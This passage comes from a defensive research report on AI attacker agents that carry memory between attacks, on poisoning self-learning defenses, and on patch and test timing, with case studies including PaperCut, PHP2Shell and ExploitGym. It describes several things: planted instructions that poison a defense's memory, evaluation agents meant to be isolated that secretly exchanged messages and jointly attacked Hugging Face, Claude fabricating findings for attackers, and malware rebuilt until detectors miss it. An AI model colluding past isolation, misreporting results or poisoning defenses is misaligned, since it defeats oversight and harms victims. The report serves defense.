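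mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c.

Below that level, the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(mμ/θ). If m = μ = 1 and θ = 4, for example, the chance is 50 percent. If memory makes the attacker's search twice as productive, θ doubles to 8 and the chance rises to 65 percent. The defender would then have to double mμ to return to 50 percent, or raise it to eight times its original level to deter the attacker completely. If complete deterrence costs more than the expected losses, the defender does better to accept some break-ins.

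### Learning the wrong lesson

A judge that flags harmless episodes as attacks can fill a defense's memory with unnecessary restrictions. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is a successful attack, and the judge catches 90 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of the others. Only about 8 percent of the flagged episodes would then be real attacks, and the defense would learn to restrict ordinary work from the rest. Actual error rates may be better or worse, but successful attacks are rare on most systems, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections.

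SED shows signs of this problem. Some of AgentHarm's harmless tasks include steps that look suspicious by themselves, such as paying a private investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked some of these tasks as harmful, and the policies SED wrote from them interfered with similar tasks. Performance was 63.1 percent when SED kept learning during the harmless tasks and 64.7 percent when its memory was frozen. Noor and Jiang found the same effect in their own tests and call it self-poisoning.

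The researchers also showed that an attacker can deliberately make SED distrust legitimate requests. In a simulated workplace chat system, a planted instruction got the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The judge correctly identified the harm, but SED often learned to distrust requests to add people in general. In ten runs with a small Nemotron model as the agent, it completed 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people (36 percent) after a single such episode, compared with all 50 without it. A second set of ten runs gave 52 percent.

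The agent still completed all the unrelated tasks, and the original attack failed in all 60 later attempts. A test that measured only attack success would therefore have shown no problem. The harmful policy stayed in memory, but its effect weakened as the agent handled more harmless requests.

This kind of poisoning works only if the first attack succeeds. Three newer models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, did not follow the planted instructions, so SED had nothing to learn from. Five more direct attempts to corrupt SED's memory or deceive its judge also failed. The weakness seems to be mainly in how SED generalizes from a real attack.

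Poisoning had a comparable effect on *Membrane* (2026), a defense that stores examples of harmful requests together with similar harmless ones. When a fifth of the new entries were poisoned, the attack success rate rose only from 2.1 to 2.5 percent, while wrongful refusals rose from 10.8 to 15.4 percent. An attacker who could write directly to the memory raised wrongful refusals to 32.1 percent. Poisoning therefore mainly disrupted the service, which could still harm a company whose customers depend on it.

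Pairing harmful examples with harmless ones helps a defense learn to tell them apart. FORK and the Sangfor system do this in training, and Noor and Jiang found that showing SED a matching legitimate request made its policies less restrictive. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes the broader problem as deciding which changes a system may keep.

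Noor and Jiang built such a check for SED. Before SED saves a policy, a model writes eight legitimate requests of the same general kind, and the check tests whether the policy would block them. It also looks for policies that restrict an action without considering who asked for it. If a policy is too broad, SED tries up to twice to narrow it so that it still recognizes the original attack. Of 25 proposed policies, 15 were already narrow enough and SED narrowed nine more. The remaining policy was still too broad after both attempts, but SED kept it because it recognized the attack. That policy continued to block some legitimate requests.

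## What real attacks have shown

In several real campaigns, investigators have found attackers' agents carrying notes from one session to the next, but they have not yet been able to measure how much the notes helped. Researchers who test an attacker agent can read its memory, wipe it and run the agent again, while people who investigate real intrusions usually see only the attack. An agent that is merely fast or persistent can then look as if it is learning.

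### The campaign against PaperCut servers

PaperCut is software that schools, companies and public bodies use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 its maker disclosed two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. GreyNoise, a security company that observes attacks through its own sensor network, reports that four days later a probably Russian-speaking attacker began using AI to develop a working attack from the two flaws.

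The attacker started with an empty workspace, broke into a real organization just under four hours later, and gained full administrative control of its network about two hours after that. On the morning of 1 September, the attacker launched the main campaign with hundreds of agents, which got into 11 organizations within 26 seconds and 78 within the first hour. By the following afternoon they had compromised at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. The agents collected login details from 280 of the servers but gained full control of the network at only 12 organizations.

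The first break-ins were fast because the attacker had prepared, not because the agents learned from each victim. Twenty-six seconds is too little time to study one intrusion and revise the next, so the agents were presumably running the same finished exploit in parallel.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* provides better evidence of learning. Blackpoint, another security company, traced an intrusion to a server where the attacker had left working files open to anyone. The files included dated notes on finished work, obstacles, code changes and next steps, so that a later session could continue where an earlier one had stopped. Some notes read as if an AI assistant had written them for its user, and one records that a long scan was "interrupted by user". The attacker also had an off-the-shelf memory product for AI agents, though its presence doesn't prove the agents used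 it.

The notes led to changes in the attacker's tools. One file from 1 September grouped 291 failed targets by where the attack had failed, and later runs handled some of these groups separately. After one batch failed, a new version of the tools accounted for a difference in how some servers were set up, and the next pass completed the attack on eight more targets. Another change corrected the attacker's success check, which had been counting some attempts as successes before the attacker had any access. Jailbreaking agents can store the same kind of false success in their libraries. The attacker also lost an earlier fix while adding a new feature and restored it after a review.

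The agents learned from experience in the sense used in this report, because failures at some organizations changed how they attacked others while the model presumably stayed the same. But the learning was narrow. Every target ran the same product, so the campaign resembled repeated practice on copies of one system. Many of the lessons went into ordinary program code that would be of little use against other software. Blackpoint cautions that the files don't identify the model behind every change or show that the agents made every decision themselves.

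The contribution of the revisions is harder to measure. GreyNoise counted just over 223 compromised systems by the end of 1 September and 440 by the next afternoon, but the attacker was also adding targets, and the tools could retry failed ones for up to 100 rounds. Suppose an attacker tries 500 servers, half with a 50 percent chance of being compromised per attempt and half with a 2 percent chance. The first round compromises about 130 servers, and retrying the rest brings the total to about 233 after three rounds, although the attacker has learned nothing. The success rate per attempt drops from 26 percent in the first round to 12 percent in the third because fewer easy targets remain. Neither a rising total nor a falling success rate therefore shows whether an attacker has learned. The eight extra targets are stronger evidence of learning because they followed a particular fix, but nobody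 reran the old version on them for comparison.

The agents didn't always follow their written instructions. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, which GreyNoise says dated from earlier campaigns, but 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on that list, according to GreyNoise's country figures. GreyNoise doesn't know why. Errors in the location data could explain some of these, but Blackpoint found a later instruction to keep four of the listed countries out of new target lists, which suggests that the attacker had noticed the problem.

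The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex but used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its main models. If the attacker ran the model on their own machines, no AI company could have noticed the campaign and closed the attacker's account. Even if a company had closed the account, the notes would have remained, and another model could have read them. SelfOp's skill documents similarly worked for a model that hadn't written them.

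### An espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

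Claude kept its working context across sessions over several days, so the operators could resume without reconstructing its progress. It also kept structured notes on the systems it found, the login details it collected and the techniques it used. The notes made it easier for one operator to take over from another, and Anthropic has evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams.

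This is mostly the kind of memory that PentestGPT's task tree provided, which helps an agent keep track of one long job. Claude worked on several targets at once and kept a separate context for each, so it wouldn't automatically have applied what it learned from one target to the others. The notes listed techniques, so the operators could have reused them across targets themselves, but Anthropic describes no case in which experience with one victim improved an attack on another.

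The notes were also only as reliable as the agent that wrote them. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results carefully. If they had missed an error, a later session could have treated it as fact.

### Later cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including one with a memory much closer to those of the experimental systems. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organizations. Their agents kept target lists, stolen login details, the state of each operation and standing instructions from one session to the next. Findings from each round of reconnaissance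 went into this memory, which helped select targets for the next round.

The same group ran agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products. The agents drew on a knowledge base they built up over time, much as Co-RedTeam consults its stored vulnerability patterns. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. Without figures for earlier months, or for the same agents with an empty knowledge base, we can't tell whether the accumulated knowledge or the constant work led to these findings.

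Another group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, had agents monitor whether security products recognized its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Here an adaptive attacker faced a fixed defense and got feedback almost as clear as a captured flag. However, revising malware until it passes requires memory of only the current task, and Anthropic doesn't report that later rebuilds took fewer tries. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the written skills that guided the agents, so a person did much of the learning that the model in SelfOp did by revising its own skill document. Anthropic warns that such a loop of testing and rebuilding could, "at least in theory", outpace defenders who write new detections.

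In a third case, Russian-speaking criminals found one attack method that worked and repeated it against about thirty AI companies in about four days, with small adjustments for each. They wanted access to an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic but never got it. Reusing one successful method is weak evidence that the group's agents were improving.

Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they orchestrate AI, and no longer by their technical skill. Orchestration includes memory, but also dividing up the work and deciding when a person should step in, so this conclusion is consistent with learning playing a role but doesn't show that it does.

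### More attacks, but familiar weaknesses

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on cyber defense, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's judgment that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers mostly used agent software designed for red teaming, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC says the agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability.

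The NCSC does say that these agents learn instantly from their failures, and that they are fast, thorough and cheap. "Instantly" suggests that they adjust within an attempt, and the remark doesn't show that they carry lessons from one victim to the next. A rise in attacks doesn't show this either, since cheaper and faster tools would increase the number of attacks even if every agent started from nothing.

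The timing of the rise is also a little uncertain. Three weeks earlier, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding far more flaws but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation. The two statements may be based on different measures, or victims' reports may have reached the agency late.

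For now, the agents' activity is noisy and easy to detect, possibly in part because they practice on unmonitored targets. The NCSC warns that future software may be built for stealth, but it also says that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The PaperCut campaign offers some support for this, because an ordinary web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website, blocked the attacker in at least one case.

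Some campaigns have achieved very little. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* summarizes an investigation by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team. The attacker tried more than 460 targets, but the AI compromised none by itself, and people carried out all three confirmed break-ins by hand. Both of the AI's own attempts failed because the targets required a login. Unit 42 considered the margin narrow because weaker default settings would have let the agent in. Such settings would have helped an agent without memory just as much.

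### Experience pooled between agents

An attacker agent can also benefit from the experience of other agents working at the same time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some put their own task at risk by running experiments to gain information for the others. Agents that started days later could use earlier findings, so the shared messages worked as a long-term memory that nobody had designed.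 This evidence is stronger than that from the criminal cases, because METR could read both the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. However, METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its findings concern an evaluation that went wrong, with far more agents than most attackers could afford.

### What investigators cannot see

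An attacker's memory normally stays on the attacker's own machines. Investigators saw the PaperCut notes only because the attacker had left them exposed, and several other cases came to light the same way. The security company CloudSEK found agent session transcripts and a separate folder for each target on an attacker's open server. The agent logs behind *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* also came from open directories. Attackers who protect their files are largely missing from this evidence. They may also be more capable, so the published cases could understate how well attackers use memory.

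Even an open directory gives an incomplete picture. In the Thai case, the files investigators reviewed did not make clear how the attacker first got in. For the PaperCut campaign, *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit*, from the security company Hunt.io, reports 2,165 logged attempts and only five confirmed interactive sessions, while GreyNoise counts 440 compromised servers. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because an attacker can run commands on a server without opening an interactive session. But a success rate calculated from the logs alone could be very misleading.

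A company that provides the model can see the agent's requests and often the notes that the agent reads. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used. If an attacker switches to another company's model halfway through an attack, Anthropic can't see the rest, and the attacker keeps any notes saved elsewhere. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish because they are notable and new, and it warns that they are not typical, so they can't show how common agent memory is among attackers.

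Victims see the least evidence of whether an attacker has learned from experience. A victim's logs may show a break-in that succeeded on the first try, but that could be due to lessons from a hundred other organizations, a well-tested exploit or luck. An attacker who practiced elsewhere would also leave fewer failed attempts, so the more useful the memory, the less evidence of it a victim is likely to notice. Comparing many victims' logs chronologically could reveal changes in the attacker's methods, but not whether an agent or a person chose them.

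Investigators who recover an attacker's notes could run a better test. In an isolated laboratory, they could make the comparison that Lorica recommends, using copies of systems that the notes don't cover. Blackpoint recovered enough dated notes from the PaperCut campaign to make such a test conceivable, but its investigation reconstructed the attacker's actions and did not measure how much the notes helped.

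## How often defenses need updating

The attacker in the PaperCut campaign started with an empty workspace and first broke in less than four hours later. If a defender updates once a month, such an attacker may have weeks to use what it finds. That time depends on how long each update stays effective and how soon the next one comes.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose that defenders update a system every D days. After each update, an attacker needs t days to find a way around it, and this bypass then works until the next update. The system is exposed for a share

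max(0, 1 − t/D)

of the time. This model is only an illustration, and the numbers in the table are invented.

| Days to find a bypass (t) | Days between updates (D) | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 67% |
| 5 | 30 | 83% |
| 5 | 7 | 29% |

Only the ratio of t to D matters, so if an attacker becomes twice as fast, a defender who updates monthly can get back to 67 percent by updating every 15 days.

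Memory may shorten t because an update usually changes only part of a defense, and notes about the rest remain accurate. An update could also make old notes misleading, which would lengthen t. Nobody seems to have measured t after the same update with a full and an empty memory. MemoAttack's attempts per request fell by almost half as its memory filled, but its targets never changed. Attackers do carry notes of this kind. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports that in October and early November 2026 attackers' agents sent the company's decoy servers requests containing working memory from their campaigns.

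The formula assumes that every update sends the attacker back to the start. An update that blocks one prompt, or one version of an exploit, may delay the attacker by only a day of rewording. With t = 1, weekly updates leave the system exposed 86 percent of the time, which is worse than monthly updates that each delay the attacker by ten days. Updates that miss the weakness entirely make no difference at any frequency.

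Real attackers also don't need the same number of days each time. If they have the same chance of success every day and need τ days on average, the exposed share becomes

1 − (τ/D)(1 − e^(−D/τ)).

This hardly changes the results for monthly updates. But with τ = 5 and weekly updates, exposure rises from 29 to 46 percent. With updates every five days, exposure is 37 percent, whereas the simple formula gives zero. So updating just ahead of the attacker's average time is not enough, because some attackers succeed earlier by chance.

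### Exploiting and patching software

In software, defenders are delayed first while the developer writes a patch and then while the owner of each system installs it. Attackers often exploit a flaw before either step is finished. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that in 2025 exploitation began an average of seven days before the patch came out. The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

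The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, measures the time from the disclosure of a flaw to its first confirmed exploitation. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports the dashboard's estimates as one week in 2025 and one day in 2026. The two averages for 2025 are two weeks apart, probably in part because they start from different events. Both cover only flaws that somebody exploited, and a handful that attackers used months in advance can pull an average below zero. The dashboard's figure for 2027, an average of one minute, is an extrapolation and deserves much less weight.

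System owners are far slower. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that organizations took a median of 43 days to patch flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, longer than the year before, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. The median organization had 16 of these flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) writes that defenders are working harder and still falling behind. His employer, the security company Qualys, contributed more than a billion patching records to the study.

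If attackers start one day after disclosure and the owner patches on day 43, the system is exposed for 42 days. The figure is rough because the one-day average and the 43-day median come from different sets of flaws, but it suggests that most of the exposure comes after a patch is available.

Publishing a patch can also trigger attacks, because anyone can compare the old and new code to see what the developers fixed. In July 2026, WordPress released a fix for a serious flaw in its website software. Patchstack, a company that protects WordPress sites, saw the first real attempts to exploit it about 90 minutes after the release. By then, the corrected code had been public for three hours.

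### From a known flaw to a working attack

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It used 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the developers' patch. It then had two hours to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have and capture a flag. Another agent checked whether it had used the intended flaw.

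The researchers did the main runs without standard protections, such as randomizing where a program keeps its data in memory. They then turned these protections on and repeated the tasks that had succeeded.

| Model | Attacks through the intended flaw, protections off | Still successful, protections on | Flags captured through any flaw, protections off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 |
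| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 |

The best agent turned 17 percent of the flaws into working attacks without the protections and about 5 percent with them. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded, they took less than an hour on average. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.5 cost roughly $260 per working attack, including failed attempts. Mythos Preview was still producing new working attacks at the end of the six-hour limit, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

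In 90 cases GPT-5.5 captured the flag through a flaw other than the intended one, and Mythos Preview did so in 69 (last column of the table). Sometimes the agent found a more useful flaw nearby, and sometimes it gave up on the intended one and searched the code for others. Patching only the announced flaw would not have stopped these attacks. However, the targets were old versions of the software, so some of the other flaws may have been in the agents' training data.

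The agents had two advantages that an outside attacker may lack: an input that triggered the flaw, and access to models with the providers' safety filters switched off. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an attack on any task. But the success rates may have been lower because each agent had only one attempt per flaw and carried no notes from one flaw to the next, and some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. The models also date from the first half of 2026, so the success rates are already slightly out of date.

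### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70 percent of the world's websites use the programming language PHP. In August 2026 the security company Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found that attackers could use two old flaws in PHP to take over servers. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that a small group kept this secret for about ten weeks while developers prepared a fix with more than 10,000 lines of new code. Details began to leak in the last two days of that period, when reference numbers for the flaws appeared on forums, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit, and another company released software packages that already contained the fix.

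The official patch came out on 21 October. One of Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the necessary information (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*). Further attempts, apparently from several attackers, followed in the hours before the release. Amazon's post, quoted in Tsai (2026, *PHP2Shell*), leaves open whether any of these early attempts would have worked on a real system.

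Many organizations give themselves seven or 30 days to fix critical flaws in systems that face the internet. Amazon argued that attackers now move too fast for these deadlines, and that organizations should measure patching time in hours. The volume of attempted attacks supports this view. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by late that evening.

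The record of actual break-ins gives weaker support. By 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of no successful attack (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). A company that protects more than five million WordPress sites had blocked over 74,000 attempts and had seen no confirmed compromises. Tsai quotes one possible explanation, that the attack works on a quiet test server but often fails on a busy one.

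Some attacks then succeeded. A decoy server recorded a working attack, with evidence dated 24 October. The next day, researchers at the security company Dream found traces of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) counts 24 compromised firewalls. Both discoveries came within four days of the patch, so a seven-day deadline was too long for at least some owners. The discoveries don't show that owners had only hours, but break-ins are often discovered late, so there may have been earlier ones.

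Patching within hours also requires preparation. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had installed. An up-to-date software inventory, prepared long before October, would have saved them much of that time.

### Updating AI models

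A company that hosts an AI model can update it for every user at once, which avoids the 43 days that owners take to install a patch. It loses this advantage when it publishes the model's weights, because people can keep using the copies they have downloaded.

The quickest change is a new rule, either an instruction to the model or a filter for certain text. A person can write one in minutes, and Self-Evolving Defense writes its policies automatically after a single harmful episode. Rules cost almost nothing to deploy, but a narrow rule may miss altered attacks, as the text-matching rules in *Rapid Response* sometimes did. Rules that are too broad may block legitimate work, as some of Self-Evolving Defense's policies did.

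Retraining a guard model takes longer, because the developer has to produce training examples and check for false alarms. It still takes fairly little compute, since a guard is usually much smaller than the model it protects. One example of each attack method was enough in *Rapid Response*, so a developer's response time may depend less on training than on noticing that first example.

Retraining the main model is the slowest and most expensive option. It can damage other abilities, so the developer has to repeat many tests before releasing the new version. Retraining may make the model itself harder to fool, regardless of the filters around it, but the adaptive attacks on MetaSecAlign showed that this is not guaranteed.

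Developers seldom publish how long a repair took. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Earlier that year, in a case that involved no attacker, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively agreeable. OpenAI said it changed the model's instructions about two days after completing the release, then needed about another day to restore the previous version. Restoring an old version is much faster than training a new one, but it doesn't stop a jailbreak that also works on the old version.

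### What hurried patches can break

Faster updates leave less time for testing. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a series of failures in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration. The aviation agency's network fault grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

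Only the NSA's outage has a reported link to hurried patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up as expected after the agency patched the PHP flaws. The NSA said only that its network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true if staff installed the patches during that maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun deploying in the summer. Months of gradual deployment had not revealed the defect, so the outage is a poor argument for slowing down.

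Defenders have caused disruption in other cases too. Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025) attributes a December 2025 outage to Cloudflare's effort to protect websites from a critical flaw. Some owners deliberately accept downtime. During the PHP emergency, security advisers suggested taking affected services offline until owners could patch them, and Japanese banks went offline.

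Whether to test a patch for another week depends on how likely the patch is to cause an outage and how likely attackers are to break in before it is installed. Suppose an outage would cost $200,000, and a week of testing lowers its probability from 5 to 1 percent. The testing then saves $8,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $2 million, waiting makes sense only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.4 percent. The chance is probably higher than that for an internet-facing server with a flaw already under attack and may be far lower for an isolated machine, so a single deadline for every system makes little sense.

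### Protection before a patch exists

Patching, however frequent, can't protect a system from a flaw its developers haven't found. Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, told a conference in November 2026 that organizations "can't patch their way out of AI". As Coker reports, he recommends assuming that attackers will get in and limiting what they can do once inside. Organizations can allow only approved programs to run, give every agent and access key only the privileges it needs (least privilege), and inspect data before it leaves a device.

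He also described a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, in which AI agents worked independently once they were inside. Defenders detected the attack within 19 minutes, but they took 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain it. Automatically cutting off the affected machines might have shortened the 19-hour delay, but a faster patch or a better alarm would not have.

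ExploitGym measured how well standard protections work without updates for particular flaws. The same protections stopped 71 percent of Mythos Preview's working attacks and 82 percent of GPT-5.5's. In the PHP case, malicious code on a server could at first do only what PHP had permission to do, so the attackers who took over 25 servers needed a second exploit to gain full control. If that exploit had failed, their access would have remained limited.

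In the exposure model, if an attacker needs five days to find a bypass and the defender updates monthly, the system is exposed 83 percent of the time. An isolation barrier that stops seven out of ten bypasses from doing any harm would reduce that figure to 25 percent, slightly better than the 29 percent from weekly updates without isolation. A barrier also helps from the first hour, before there is an update to install. However, attackers can learn to get around barriers too, and an agent's notes on one barrier may help with similar ones elsewhere.

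O'Brien works for a company that sells many of these protections, and he understates the value of patching. Tsai quotes a PHP core developer who said the only mitigation for the two flaws was to patch or upgrade. Isolation gives defenders time and limits the damage, but the flaw remains until someone fixes it.

### How often to test

A safety test just before release examines a defense when attackers have had the least time to study it. In the exposure model, the system would pass such a test whether the first bypass takes a day or a year to find. A more informative test would estimate t by recording how much time and money an attacker agent needs to bypass the defense. Wei and colleagues proposed similar assessments, in which the tester improves the agent within a fixed budget. To see whether experience helps attackers bypass updates sooner, a developer could test each new version with two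 copies of the same agent, one with its notes on the previous version and one without.

Testing with a single model would miss many flaws that other models can exploit. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit 56 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 was the only one to exploit another 26.

A new bypass can appear at any time between tests. Suppose tests take place every T days and each has a probability d of detecting a bypass that already exists. On average, the bypass then goes unnoticed for

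T × (1/d − 1/2)

days, unless someone reports it first. If each test catches half of the bypasses, weekly tests leave one unnoticed for about ten days and yearly tests for a year and a half. Even a perfect yearly test would take six months on average.

Thorough tests are too expensive to run all the time. One pass of GPT-5.5 through all of ExploitGym cost about $31,000 by the researchers' estimate, so a weekly pass would cost about $1.6 million a year. A large developer could afford a full pass for every release and run a small selection of tests daily. Repeating the full set would also make sense after an event that could change the result, such as a new tool or permission for the model, a public jailbreak, or the release of a much stronger attacker model.

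Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A year is far too long between checks on whether defenses still work. If attackers found a bypass ten days after an audit and the developer changed nothing until the next one, the model would be exposed for 97 percent of the year.

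But auditors can also examine things that change more slowly, such as how long the developer took to repair each bypass it learned of during the year, whether it then tested for variants, and how often old weaknesses came back. A median repair time of 20 days, for example, is probably still a fair guide to the developer's speed several months later. The developer would have to record the dates during the year, because auditors can't easily reconstruct them at the end.
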